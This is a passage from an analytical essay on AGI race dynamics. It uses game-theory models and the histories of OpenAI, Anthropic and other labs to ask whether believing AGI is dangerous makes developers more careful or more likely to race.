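On this account, a warning shot would help only if it led governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose. Governments could require developers to post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy an uncertified AGI. To stop deployments that are bad for the two players combined, the forfeit would have to be twice D, which, according to the paper, nobody could afford. Governments could instead make the winner share the prize. In the example with D at 300, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of it.

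### Whether the rival would also wait

The comparison in *Strategic Preemption* deliberately omits the possibility that neither player deploys, because the paper describes a race already under way, in which players assume that a rival will continue. It contrasts this with a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who studied the choice players face before a race begins. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

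*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, similarly argues that whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. People who think AI developers are in this position conclude that no agreement to stop could last.

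In its model, nothing changes if nobody builds a superintelligent AI. If one side builds it, either both sides suffer a catastrophe or the builder wins at the other's expense. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table gives one side's expected payoff if winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a catastrophe −90.

| Chance of catastrophe | Its choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival builds |
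|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Build | 5 | −4.5 |
| 5% | Pause | 0 | −14 |
| 20% | Build | −10 | −18 |
| 20% | Pause | 0 | −26 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, building is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, a developer does best to pause if its rival pauses and to build if its rival builds. This is a stag hunt, with one Nash equilibrium in which both pause and another in which both build, and both developers prefer the first. With these payoffs, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at 10 percent. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more.

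The table also explains the disagreement with *Strategic Preemption*. If the rival builds, the catastrophe happens whether or not this side builds, so its size doesn't affect the choice between building and pausing. If the rival pauses, the catastrophe happens only if this side builds, so its size matters a lot. Whether fear restrains a developer therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do.

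A shared belief that AGI is dangerous makes a pause possible, but each developer must also expect the others to pause, so the essay treats verification and assurance as the hard part. It also isn't enough for most developers to hold the belief. A developer that puts the risk at 5 percent will build regardless of what the others do, and a rival that knows this will build too, even if it puts the risk at 20 percent. The commenter's worry about researchers like Goertzel, who knew the argument and rejected it, fully applies here.

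The 10 percent figure depends on a catastrophe being nine times as bad as winning is good. One reader objected that winning might be at least as good as a catastrophe is bad, since the winner could use the resources of the universe for its own values. If the two are equal, the risk has to exceed 50 percent before a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium. The same reader pointed out that a leader who hopes AGI will save them from ageing and death has a personal reason to hurry. However, the essay assumes that only the first AI can cause a catastrophe. Its author adds in the comments that if a loser's AI could cause one too and the risk is high enough, pausing can be the best choice whatever the rival does.

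### What rivals can see

Developers in a real race can watch one another and change their plans. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this with two firms that choose their speed at every moment. As in *Strategic Preemption*, a disaster ends the profits of both firms. But the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research, so if the leader pauses, both firms are safer, and its rival may then pause too.

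What happens depends on how the danger compares with the profits from racing. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20 percent a year, that a rival doing the same lowers them by 10 percent a year, and that safety research advances at half the speed at which firms can develop AI. Starting with both firms level with safety research, the model then gives three ranges for the danger, measured as the constant yearly risk that would be as costly as the rising risk of a race:

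- Below 5 percent a year, the firms can't sustain a permanent agreement to advance no faster than safety research, because either would gain by racing.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, racing and keeping to the pace of safety research are both equilibria.
- Above 10 percent, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Keeping to the pace of safety research still is.

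Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. If it advanced at 80 percent of the firms' top speed, they would be 2 and 4 percent.

This model supports the commenter's hope more than the others do, because firms that both recognise the danger can hold back without any outside authority. In the middle range, they can enforce the arrangement themselves by threatening to race forever if either breaks it. But a firm has to believe that the danger threatens its own profits. The model leaves out harm to everyone else, which would give firms another reason for restraint if they cared about it.

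Secrecy weakens the threat of retaliation because companies keep unreleased models in their laboratories, so a rival may learn of a breach only after a delay. If safety research moves at half speed and the delay is six months, a firm that cheats can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. In the middle range, restraint therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. Firms that believe AGI is more dangerous can tolerate a longer delay, so they need less openness from each other. With the figures above and a discount rate of 15 percent a year, the longest tolerable delay is about one year if the danger is 5.5 percent a year, and about six years if it is 7.5 percent. Above 10 percent, restraint can survive any delay.

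*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. It gives METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, as an example.

### Racing at a risk that everyone knows

In Gan's model, every company knows that racing at full speed brings a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and they race anyway. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing companies get through this period in 18 months. If a common rule made them all devote the same small share of their computing power to research, with the share chosen to maximise their combined payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6 percent.

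To explain the difference, Gan works out how much danger a month's delay has to remove before a company will accept it. If the three companies decided together, removing a risk of about 0.25 percent would be enough. A company that races on its own requires about 8.3 percent:

- 0.25 points because it would rather have its rewards sooner;
- 0.5 points because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates;
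- 7.5 points because a month's delay improves its rivals' odds of winning the commercial prize.

Most of the pressure therefore comes from the prize, and knowing about the danger doesn't remove it.

So one company's restraint achieves far less than a rule that binds all three. The last column of the table, calculated from Gan's figures, shows each company's chance of winning the prize without a catastrophe when all follow the rule, compared with about 8 percent when all race.

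| Computing power used for research | Chance of catastrophe if one company does this | If all three do | Each company's chance of winning safely if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% | 16% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% | 31% |

One company adopting the limit alone achieves 27 to 30 percent of the risk reduction that would come from a rule binding all three. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't hold, because each would gain by speeding up again while the others kept their word.

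The strictest limit in the table nearly stops research. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47 percent.

All these numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the contest for the prize to an assumed racing speed. The model therefore shows how much the prize would have to matter if real companies race this hard because of it, but not whether they do.

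The results also depend on how dangerous racing is assumed to be. If racing carries a 25 percent risk, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and a racing company will accept a month's delay even if that removes a risk of only 1.7 percent. If racing carries a risk below about 12 percent, companies will race at least as hard as Gan assumes even without a contest, because they are impatient and don't count the danger to others. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, although these estimates don't assume that companies go through a takeoff at full speed.

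Gan finds one way to slow the race without limiting anyone's research. If every company immediately published all its findings on AI capabilities, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of the research it added, so they would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some of their work secret, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish.

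### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026 much of the AI industry said publicly that it shared the belief. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter described in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. In September, Amodei argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slower progress would let safety research and institutions catch up, and the heads of three rival companies supported the essay.

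The next joint step covered safety checks rather than speed. On September 29, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord calls for four layers of protection at each company: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. The leaders of Microsoft, Amazon and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

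The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling signatories to press ahead, be optimistic and police themselves. Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reported that Amodei and Altman had wanted government guardrails, while Trump preferred light regulation.

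The accord sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. The accord could still reduce the danger by making companies put more effort into safety. But in the model, companies respond to better safety by racing harder. If all three companies raised the share of their computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, they would also raise the share for research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for their customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. If they put the same effort into safety but also followed a common rule on research, it would fall to about 4 percent.

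The accord also does little to reassure companies about one another. It doesn't require them to publish the auditors' findings, so a company may learn nothing about what its rivals have in their laboratories. It doesn't name a common auditor or testing method either, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so any published findings would be hard to compare. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it helps when rivals see each other's progress early, but an audit that reports only to a company's own board doesn't show rivals that progress.

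A hopeful reading of these events is that shared belief has made an agreement possible. In a stag hunt, one unconvinced developer can make a pause impossible, so it matters that the heads of four leading companies agreed within weeks that progress was too fast. The accord's signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and its text allows the commitments to become law later. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. On this reading, the companies still have to find a way to check that everyone keeps the agreement.

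A more sceptical reading is that the belief has changed what companies say but not their incentives. A company loses nothing by calling for everyone to slow down, and it would benefit if its rivals did so and it didn't. Critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front. The leading companies kept releasing new models in November. Making the accord's audits compulsory wouldn't change this, since each company could still choose its own speed. Even a voluntary agreement on speed might breach competition law.

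A company that can't trust its rivals to stop would release new models while calling for restraint under either reading, so this behavior doesn't show which reading is right. If companies could reliably check on each other, they would hold back by choice in the stag hunt, but in Gan's model each would still gain by speeding up, so they would need a rule with penalties. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is some evidence that belief can slow a company down without such a rule, but six weeks is far less than the years of delay that Gan's common rule would impose. Until there is a common rule or a way to check, a developer estimating its chance of being first should give little weight to its rivals' statements that they are worried too.

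## How the belief changes who is in the race

All the estimates so far cover how believing that AGI is dangerous changes the speed and care of each developer on a fixed list. The belief also changes who is on the list, because fear of AGI has led some people to found AI companies and others to leave them or never start one.

Someone without a project has no chance of building the first AGI. If believing that AGI is dangerous leads them to found a company, their chance of building the first one rises above zero, and so does their chance of building one that is both first and friendly. Their company is also a new competitor for every other developer.

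Suppose four equal projects each have a 1 percent chance of finishing in any month, and a worried founder starts a fifth with the same chance. The founder's P rises from zero to 20 percent, while each rival's falls from 25 to 20 percent. The first AGI arrives after 20 months on average instead of 25. If the newcomer's q is 50 percent and everyone else's is 30, the chance that the first AGI is friendly rises from 30 to 34 percent. That gain disappears if the extra hurry lowers everyone's q by four points. This could easily happen, because safety researchers have five fewer months on average, and teams in the 2013 model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman take less care when they have more competitors.

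### Founding a company out of fear

OpenAI is the best documented case. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects its founders' emails, many of which became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of the founders, brought against it in 2024. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed that their laboratory should create the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement". In a November email, which OpenAI has also published, he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

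At the 2026 trial, Musk testified that OpenAI grew out of an argument with Google cofounder Larry Page. He said Page told him it would be fine for AI to wipe out all humans as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*). This is Musk's account of a private conversation, and he gave it while suing a competitor. But evidence submitted before the trial indicates that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

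OpenAI's founders feared both an AGI that nobody could control and one that obeyed somebody else. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, which Google had bought two years earlier, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, but they wrote that the company structure Musk wanted would let Musk become a dictator too.

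A developer who fears an uncontrollable AGI gains nothing by building it first, so it has a reason to enter the race only if it expects to build AGI more safely than the others. A developer who fears a rival's power has a reason to hurry even if it is no safer than that rival. In the 2013 model, fear of a rival corresponds to high enmity, which leads teams to take fewer safety precautions.

Within two years of OpenAI's founding, its leaders were giving safety as a reason to go faster. In July 2017 Sutskever argued that being in the business of building safe AGI required the best AI results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". Brockman stated the fear of an uncontrolled system most clearly. In January 2018 he wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the same email he described plans to increase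 the staff from about 40 at the beginning of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and to build custom hardware and a massive data center.

Fear was not the only motive. *A Billion-Dollar Myth*, an essay about the trial, interprets the lawsuit as a fight over control. It cites Brockman's testimony that Musk wanted to be chief executive and connected this ambition to a plan for a city on Mars, which he expected to cost $80 billion. According to *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026), OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk occasionally yelled at people for not moving fast enough. Altman testified that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026). The emails of 2015 are better evidence of fear than these statements from the trial, because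 their writers had no lawsuit to win. However, the writers were trying to recruit each other, and appealing to a shared danger is a good way to recruit people.

Musk later founded a second company while holding the same belief. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he launched xAI later that year. CursDeGuvernare's *Elon Musk, interviu*, which summarises an interview he gave to The Economist in July 2026, reports that he still sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that robots will destroy humanity. He said he couldn't stop AI if he wanted to, so he could either be sad about it or join in. He also said people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if one existed, because the most likely outcome is abundance. Curiosity seems to play a part too, as *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025)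 reports that he would still want to be there to see that outcome. The judge in the OpenAI case called it ironic that he was creating a company in the field whose risks his lawyers wanted to discuss.

Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI. Musk says they left because they no longer trusted Altman. CafeF's *Elon Musk muốn kiềm chế quyền lực AI của Google* presents this as Musk's opinion and mentions earlier reports of disagreements over safety, governance, research direction and commercial partners. In the constitution it publishes for its Claude models, Anthropic describes its strategy as a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming anyway, it would rather have developers who care about safety at the front than leave that position to others. Altman had justified founding OpenAI with almost the same argument, and by 2021 OpenAI was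 one of the others in Anthropic's version.

The link between worry about AGI and starting a company is weaker for DeepMind, which Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010. Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong the following year that AI was his number one risk for the century. This shows that he was worried about AI, but not that he helped start the company because he was worried about other developers. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever and two others founded in June 2024, announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only goal and only product. In their founding statement, the founders promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so they too treated safety and speed as parts of one plan.

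### Leaving because of fear

The same belief can reduce a developer's P to zero, as Goertzel thought it should for anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea. The Singularity Institute's history fits this. Yudkowsky cofounded it in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. In late 2002 he looked back at designs he had proposed in 1997, realized they could have been fatal, and decided he had to stop. As of 2008, his past mistakes had kept him from writing any code. He noticed that this lowered his standing among AGI researchers, who gave status to people with code, or at least with a start-up that would write some once funded, and very little to anyone who admitted to not being ready. By 2012 the institute was a non-profit studying AGI safety, according to the opening of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012).

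Goertzel, who rejected the Scary Idea, went on building OpenCog. He thought holding back from AGI because of speculative worries would be "an extremely bad idea", since AGI might cure diseases and help protect people from other dangerous technologies. The more worried group had left practical work to the less worried one. Neither was close to AGI, so this hardly affected the race at the time.

More recent departures have been from companies leading the race. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around AGI. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left the following month. Leike wrote that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly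 seen how hard it is to let values govern actions.

The effect on the race depends partly on where such people go. Leike joined Anthropic, taking his expertise from one leading company to another. Sutskever started a new competitor. Kokotajlo stopped working for AI developers and set up the AI Futures Project. Gan's model takes its racing speed from that project's scenario.

It also depends on what happens to the company they leave. Suppose that four equal projects each have a q of 50 percent. The most worried employees of one project quit and start a fifth, equally fast project with a q of 60 percent. Their departure lowers the old project's q to 40 percent but doesn't slow it down. The chance that the first AGI is friendly is still 50 percent, but the race now has five projects and ends sooner. The founders now have a 12 percent chance of building the first AGI and having it be friendly,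 while their old company's chance has fallen from 12.5 to 8 percent.

A company can replace the people it loses, but a public resignation may bring pressure from customers or legislators that a private objection wouldn't. Someone who stays may have little influence. Musk apparently told Brockman and Sutskever during their 2017 negotiations that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. If they were right, threats to resign will be least effective when the danger is greatest, so worried employees should make them early.

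Small signs of approval may also affect how willing people are to object. Musk once called Joshua Achiam, then an intern at OpenAI, a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety at a company meeting. Amodei, who led a safety team there, helped award Achiam a trophy of a golden donkey's backside, according to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup*. Amodei later left to start Anthropic, while Achiam stayed and was OpenAI's chief futurist by the time of the trial. A company is probably safer if its staff admire colleagues who object, and it may lose some of that culture when the people who reward objections leave.

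### Why the least worried developer may decide

Even if everyone means well and estimates the danger without bias, the developers who go ahead may be the ones who have underestimated it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the general problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects them all, and each judges independently whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm than good, most of them may see this and refrain, but it still happens if just one is too optimistic. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one will make this mistake.

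Suppose an AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and building it would be worthwhile only if the chance were below 20 percent. Each developer estimates the risk with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and builds the AGI if its estimate is below 20 percent. The table gives the results. The errors are independent in every column except the last, where half of their variance is common to all developers.

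| Number of developers | Chance that at least one builds | Average of the lowest estimate | Average of the lowest estimate if half the variance is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 58% | 18% | 22% |
| 20 | 97% | 11% | 17% |

With five developers, somebody will probably build an AGI that all five would reject if they knew the true risk. The most optimistic developer's estimate of the risk averages about 18 percent in a group of five and about 11 percent in a group of twenty. If the most optimistic developer takes the least care and therefore moves fastest, the first AGI will tend to come from someone who greatly underestimates its risk.

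Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position give weight to what the others think, instead of acting on their own judgment alone. If the five developers averaged their estimates and all followed the average, the chance that any of them goes ahead would fall from 58 percent to about 1 percent. Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel out, but it can't correct an error they all make. If every developer relies on the same misleading safety tests, their estimates will be close together and all wrong.

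The most optimistic developer may also not win, because money, computing power and talent affect speed too. If these alone determine who is fastest and are unrelated to how worried a developer is, the winner's estimate of the risk will average 30 percent, the same as the average for all developers. Even when worry slows developers down, the effect may be small. Suppose five developers in the constant-chance race start with the same resources, and each loses 1 percent of its speed for every percentage point of risk it sees. A developer that puts the risk at 18 percent is then only about 17 percent faster than one that puts it at 30, and it often loses. The winner's estimate averages about 29 percent. The figure of 18 percent therefore applies only if the least worried developer always wins.

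The leading companies in late 2026 don't fit the simple prediction. Anthropic, OpenAI and the laboratory that became Google DeepMind all had worried founders. Mark Zuckerberg had dismissed Musk's fears as "hysterical", according to an email in the archive from a journalist's assistant, but Meta isn't among the leaders despite its wealth. One likely reason is that expecting AGI leads to both fear and ambition. In 2010 or 2015, most people who didn't expect AGI in their lifetimes had no reason to fear it or to build it. Those who did expect it were more likely to do both, so the first serious entrants included an unusual number of worried people.

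However, founders who enter because they fear their rivals are selected for believing that an AGI will turn out better in their own hands. Suppose five founders each estimate their own q, with independent errors of the same size as before. The most confident founder will overestimate their q by about 12 points on average. This founder may be right about the danger of AGI in general and still enter the race by mistake. Brockman may be an example. In a January 2018 email, he wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on a path to solving the problems of safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. More than eight years later, OpenAI itself was warning that the industry had not solved them well enough.

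### Whether worried people hastened the race

Some of those involved think that people worried about AGI sped up its development. In a July 2026 interview, Musk said that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later departure from it, had sped up AI, though he had meant to prevent a single company from dominating it. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) summarizes his conclusion as every path leading to faster development. Musk runs a competitor of both companies, so he is hardly neutral, but the admission also reflects badly on him. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, Yudkowsky,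 the most worried person in the original debate, affected the race more by spreading his ideas than he would have by writing code.

The emails show some ways a new competitor speeds up the others. In December 2015, on the day OpenAI opened, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and he proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Higher pay draws more researchers into a field. OpenAI also published much of its early work, and in July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher then working for Musk at Tesla, warned that a lab that can't seriously compete with Google but publishes its research might be making things worse, because Google could copy any advance and use it on a larger scale.

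In January 2016, after someone unnamed in the archive warned Musk about the danger of openness, Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI drew nearer. For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy because it helped to recruit people. Musk agreed. A project founded to make AGI safer therefore gave its rivals free research to attract staff.

However, there is good evidence that companies would have pursued AGI anyway. DeepMind already existed when Altman wrote to Musk, and Karpathy put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, excluding computing power. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. In January 2018, Musk thought OpenAI was on a path to "certain failure" compared with Google. Without OpenAI, there would almost certainly still be a large AI industry.

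But both claims can be true, because one is about whether AGI gets built and the other is about when. Suppose a worried founder brings AGI forward by two years, and each year of safety research would have raised every developer's q by three points. Every developer's q is then six points lower than it would have been. If the new company has a 20 percent chance of being first, its q has to be 30 points higher than its rivals' to make up for this. If it comes to dominate the field and has a 50 percent chance, a 12-point advantage is enough.

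The number of companies near the front matters as well as the date. Google's lead in 2015 was long enough that it could have taken much more time to be careful without losing the race. It is uncertain whether it would have done so, given Page's attitude as Musk describes it, though a founder of Google's AGI laboratory was worried about AGI. Once OpenAI and Anthropic had caught up, no company had a lead that long.

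The claim that AGI is coming anyway also becomes more likely to be true each time somebody acts on it. In 2015 it meant that Google would probably build AGI. By 2021 Anthropic's founders could also cite OpenAI, and by 2023 Musk could cite Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each founder treated the others' work as fixed, while adding to the work that the next founder would see.

Worried founders probably brought AGI closer and put more companies at the front of the race, but nobody knows how large these effects were, and their companies may have offset some of them with better safety research. A new founder who wants to avoid the same result should ask where the project's people and money would come from. A company that hires from less careful developers slows them down, so it adds less to the total pace than one that brings new investors and researchers into the field.

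## Whether the argument is a reason to believe or disbelieve

The LessWrong commenter concluded that believing in the danger of AGI is counterproductive. Even if the belief does lower a developer's chance of building the first and friendly AGI, it doesn't follow that the developer should give up the belief. The developer may care more about whether anyone builds a friendly AGI than about being the one who does, or may be able to keep the belief and act on it differently. Many philosophers also deny that the usefulness of a belief is a reason to hold it.

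### Whose success counts

According to the commenter, the belief is bad for people who care about their children, their own well-being, a friendly AGI or their power to define the future. Of these, only the power to define the future depends much on who builds AGI first. A friendly AGI built by a rival would protect a developer's children just as well as one the developer built.

Wanting to win and wanting a good outcome can call for opposite choices. Suppose four projects are equal until one takes more care, which slows it by 20 percent but raises its q from 50 to 55 percent. The table shows how this changes that developer's own chance of success and the chance that the first AGI is friendly, whoever builds it.

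| | Without care | With care |
|---|---|---|
| This developer's AGI is first and friendly | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| The first AGI is friendly, if the rivals' q is 50% | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| The first AGI is friendly, if the rivals' q is 20% | 27.5% | 27.4% |

A developer who wants to build the first AGI and have it be friendly should skip this precaution. A developer who only wants the first AGI to be friendly, whoever builds it, should take the precaution if the rivals are as safe as the developer was without it. If the rivals are much more dangerous, the harm from losing to them more often slightly outweighs the benefit of the added safety.

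If r is the rivals' q, the chance that the first AGI is friendly is r + P(q − r). For someone with this goal, care helps only if it multiplies the project's advantage over its rivals, q − r, by more than the break-even factor, which is 1.19 here. When the rivals' q is 20 percent, care raises the advantage from 30 to 35 percentage points, a factor of 1.17, which is slightly too little. With these numbers, care makes a friendly outcome more likely whenever the rivals' q is above about 23 percent.

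The formula gives some support to the argument, made by the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, that a careful developer should race. If a project has a q of 50 percent, its three rivals each have a q of 20 percent, and it speeds up by 20 percent without becoming less safe, the chance that the first AGI is friendly rises from 27.5 to 28.6 percent.

That gain disappears if hurrying lowers the project's own q by just four points, or if the rivals hurry too and their q falls by just one and a half. The gain also depends on the developer being safer than its rivals. If it is only as safe as they are, its extra speed doesn't make a friendly AGI more likely, and if it is less safe, the speed makes one less likely. Founders who enter the race because they trust themselves more than others are poor judges of whether they are safer.

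### Changing the care instead of the belief

A developer can be careful without being convinced of the danger. Goertzel rejected the Scary Idea but still wanted to study the ethics of early systems before deciding whether to go further. Other developers may be careful because a law or a large customer requires it. A developer can also be worried and hurry anyway, as Elon Musk has with xAI.

A developer also doesn't need to be convinced that the danger is real to have good reason to take care. In the earlier example of a danger that might not be real, taking care was the better choice if the probability of danger was above about 40 percent, so a developer who put it at 50 percent should have taken care.

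A developer who believes AGI is dangerous can still skip a precaution that does more harm than good, which weakens the commenter's argument. As long as rivals don't react to what the developer believes, an accurate estimate of the danger can't put the developer at a disadvantage, because the developer can still do anything it would have done with a false estimate. In that case, the belief lowers the developer's chance of building the first AGI and making it friendly only if the developer overestimates the danger or takes more care than that goal justifies. Some people do overreact, but they could react less without giving up the belief.

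### When a false belief can pay

An accurate estimate can be a disadvantage if rivals react to what a developer thinks. Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. In 1985 John Vickers showed that an owner can gain by giving control to a manager who doesn't simply maximize profit, a practice called strategic delegation.

In Fershtman and Judd's model (*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, 1987), an owner who cares only about profit can pay a manager for a mixture of profit and sales. A manager whose pay depends partly on sales acts as if production were cheaper than it is, so the contract has the same effect as a false belief about costs.

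For example, suppose two companies each choose how many units to make. Each unit costs 40, and the market price is 100 minus the total number of units. The table, calculated from Fershtman and Judd's equations, shows what happens if one owner's contract makes the manager act as if a unit cost only 25.

| | First company's output | Second company's output | First company's profit | Second company's profit |
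|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers maximize profit | 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| First manager has the contract and the rival knows | 30 | 15 | 450 | 225 |
| First manager has the contract and the rival doesn't know | 27.5 | 20 | 344 | 250 |

The contract raises the company's profit because it makes the rival cut production. If the rival doesn't know about the contract, the company produces too much and earns less. The advantage also disappears if both owners use such contracts. When each owner chooses the best contract in reply to the other's, each company earns 288, which is less than if neither had used one.

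Fershtman and Judd found that the useful distortion reverses when companies sell different products and compete on price. An owner then wants a manager who keeps prices high, because this encourages the rival to raise its prices too.

In the 2013 model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a race between two teams resembles competition on price because each team takes more care when the other does. A team therefore gains if its rival knows that it overestimates the danger, and both teams gain if both overestimate it. But in Gan's model, if the prize is small enough, rivals speed up when one company slows down slightly. This is more like competition over output, and a company could gain if its rivals knew that it slightly underestimated the danger.

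Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that in almost every game of a broad class, a player gains from some distortion of their aims if the other players can see it. A player who moves slightly away from their best choice loses almost nothing by doing so, but can gain much more from how the others react.

In the two-team race with μ = 1 and e = 1, a team that overstates the risk by 5 percent lowers its chance of being first and friendly by only 0.07 percentage points if its rival doesn't react, and raises it by 1.1 points if the rival does. Overstating the risk by 25 percent would make the loss about 16 times as large but the gain less than four times as large, so a small overstatement offers more potential gain relative to the potential loss than a large one.

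The proof doesn't show whether overstating or understating the danger will help a developer in a given race. Heifetz and colleagues note that in several related models, players with undistorted aims do best when nobody can see what anyone else wants.

### Making a belief visible

According to Heller and Winter (2020) in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, a false belief can give its holder an advantage only if the holder is committed to acting on it and others respond to the resulting behavior. They suggest that people can commit themselves by reading only sources that share their view, following a religion or ideology passionately, or having a suitable personality, such as a naive one. Others can often see these things, at least in part.

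Heller and Winter also found that in games where each player does more for the other when it expects more in return, the false beliefs that last make each player think too well of the other. In the two-team race, a developer that overestimates its rival's care takes more care itself. Either trust in its rival or fear of AGI can therefore make a developer more careful.

For a false belief to be useful, the rival has to notice it while the believer doesn't realize it is false. That combination is odd, but *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) cites evidence that people often see a bias in others and miss it in themselves. In one survey, experienced financial managers thought other managers were likely to be overconfident but didn't recognize their own overconfidence.

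Secrecy usually removes the advantage. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that under standard assumptions, an owner can't influence rivals with a contract they can't see. But Katz thought these assumptions typically fail in practice, and that contract terms written for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk with a manager, may then commit the manager as a side effect. Similarly, if an AI company needs to give its safety staff real power to attract them, rivals may be able to guess that it has done so.

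A developer can also get the advantage of visibly exaggerating the danger without deceiving itself. It can appoint someone more worried than its leaders, give that person the power to stop a training run, and make sure its rivals know. Heifetz and colleagues note that hiring a delegate with different aims is useful in almost every game they cover. The leaders can then use their accurate estimate for other decisions. But if they can easily dismiss the delegate, they will be tempted to do so once their rivals have slowed down, and the rivals may expect this.

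### Overconfidence

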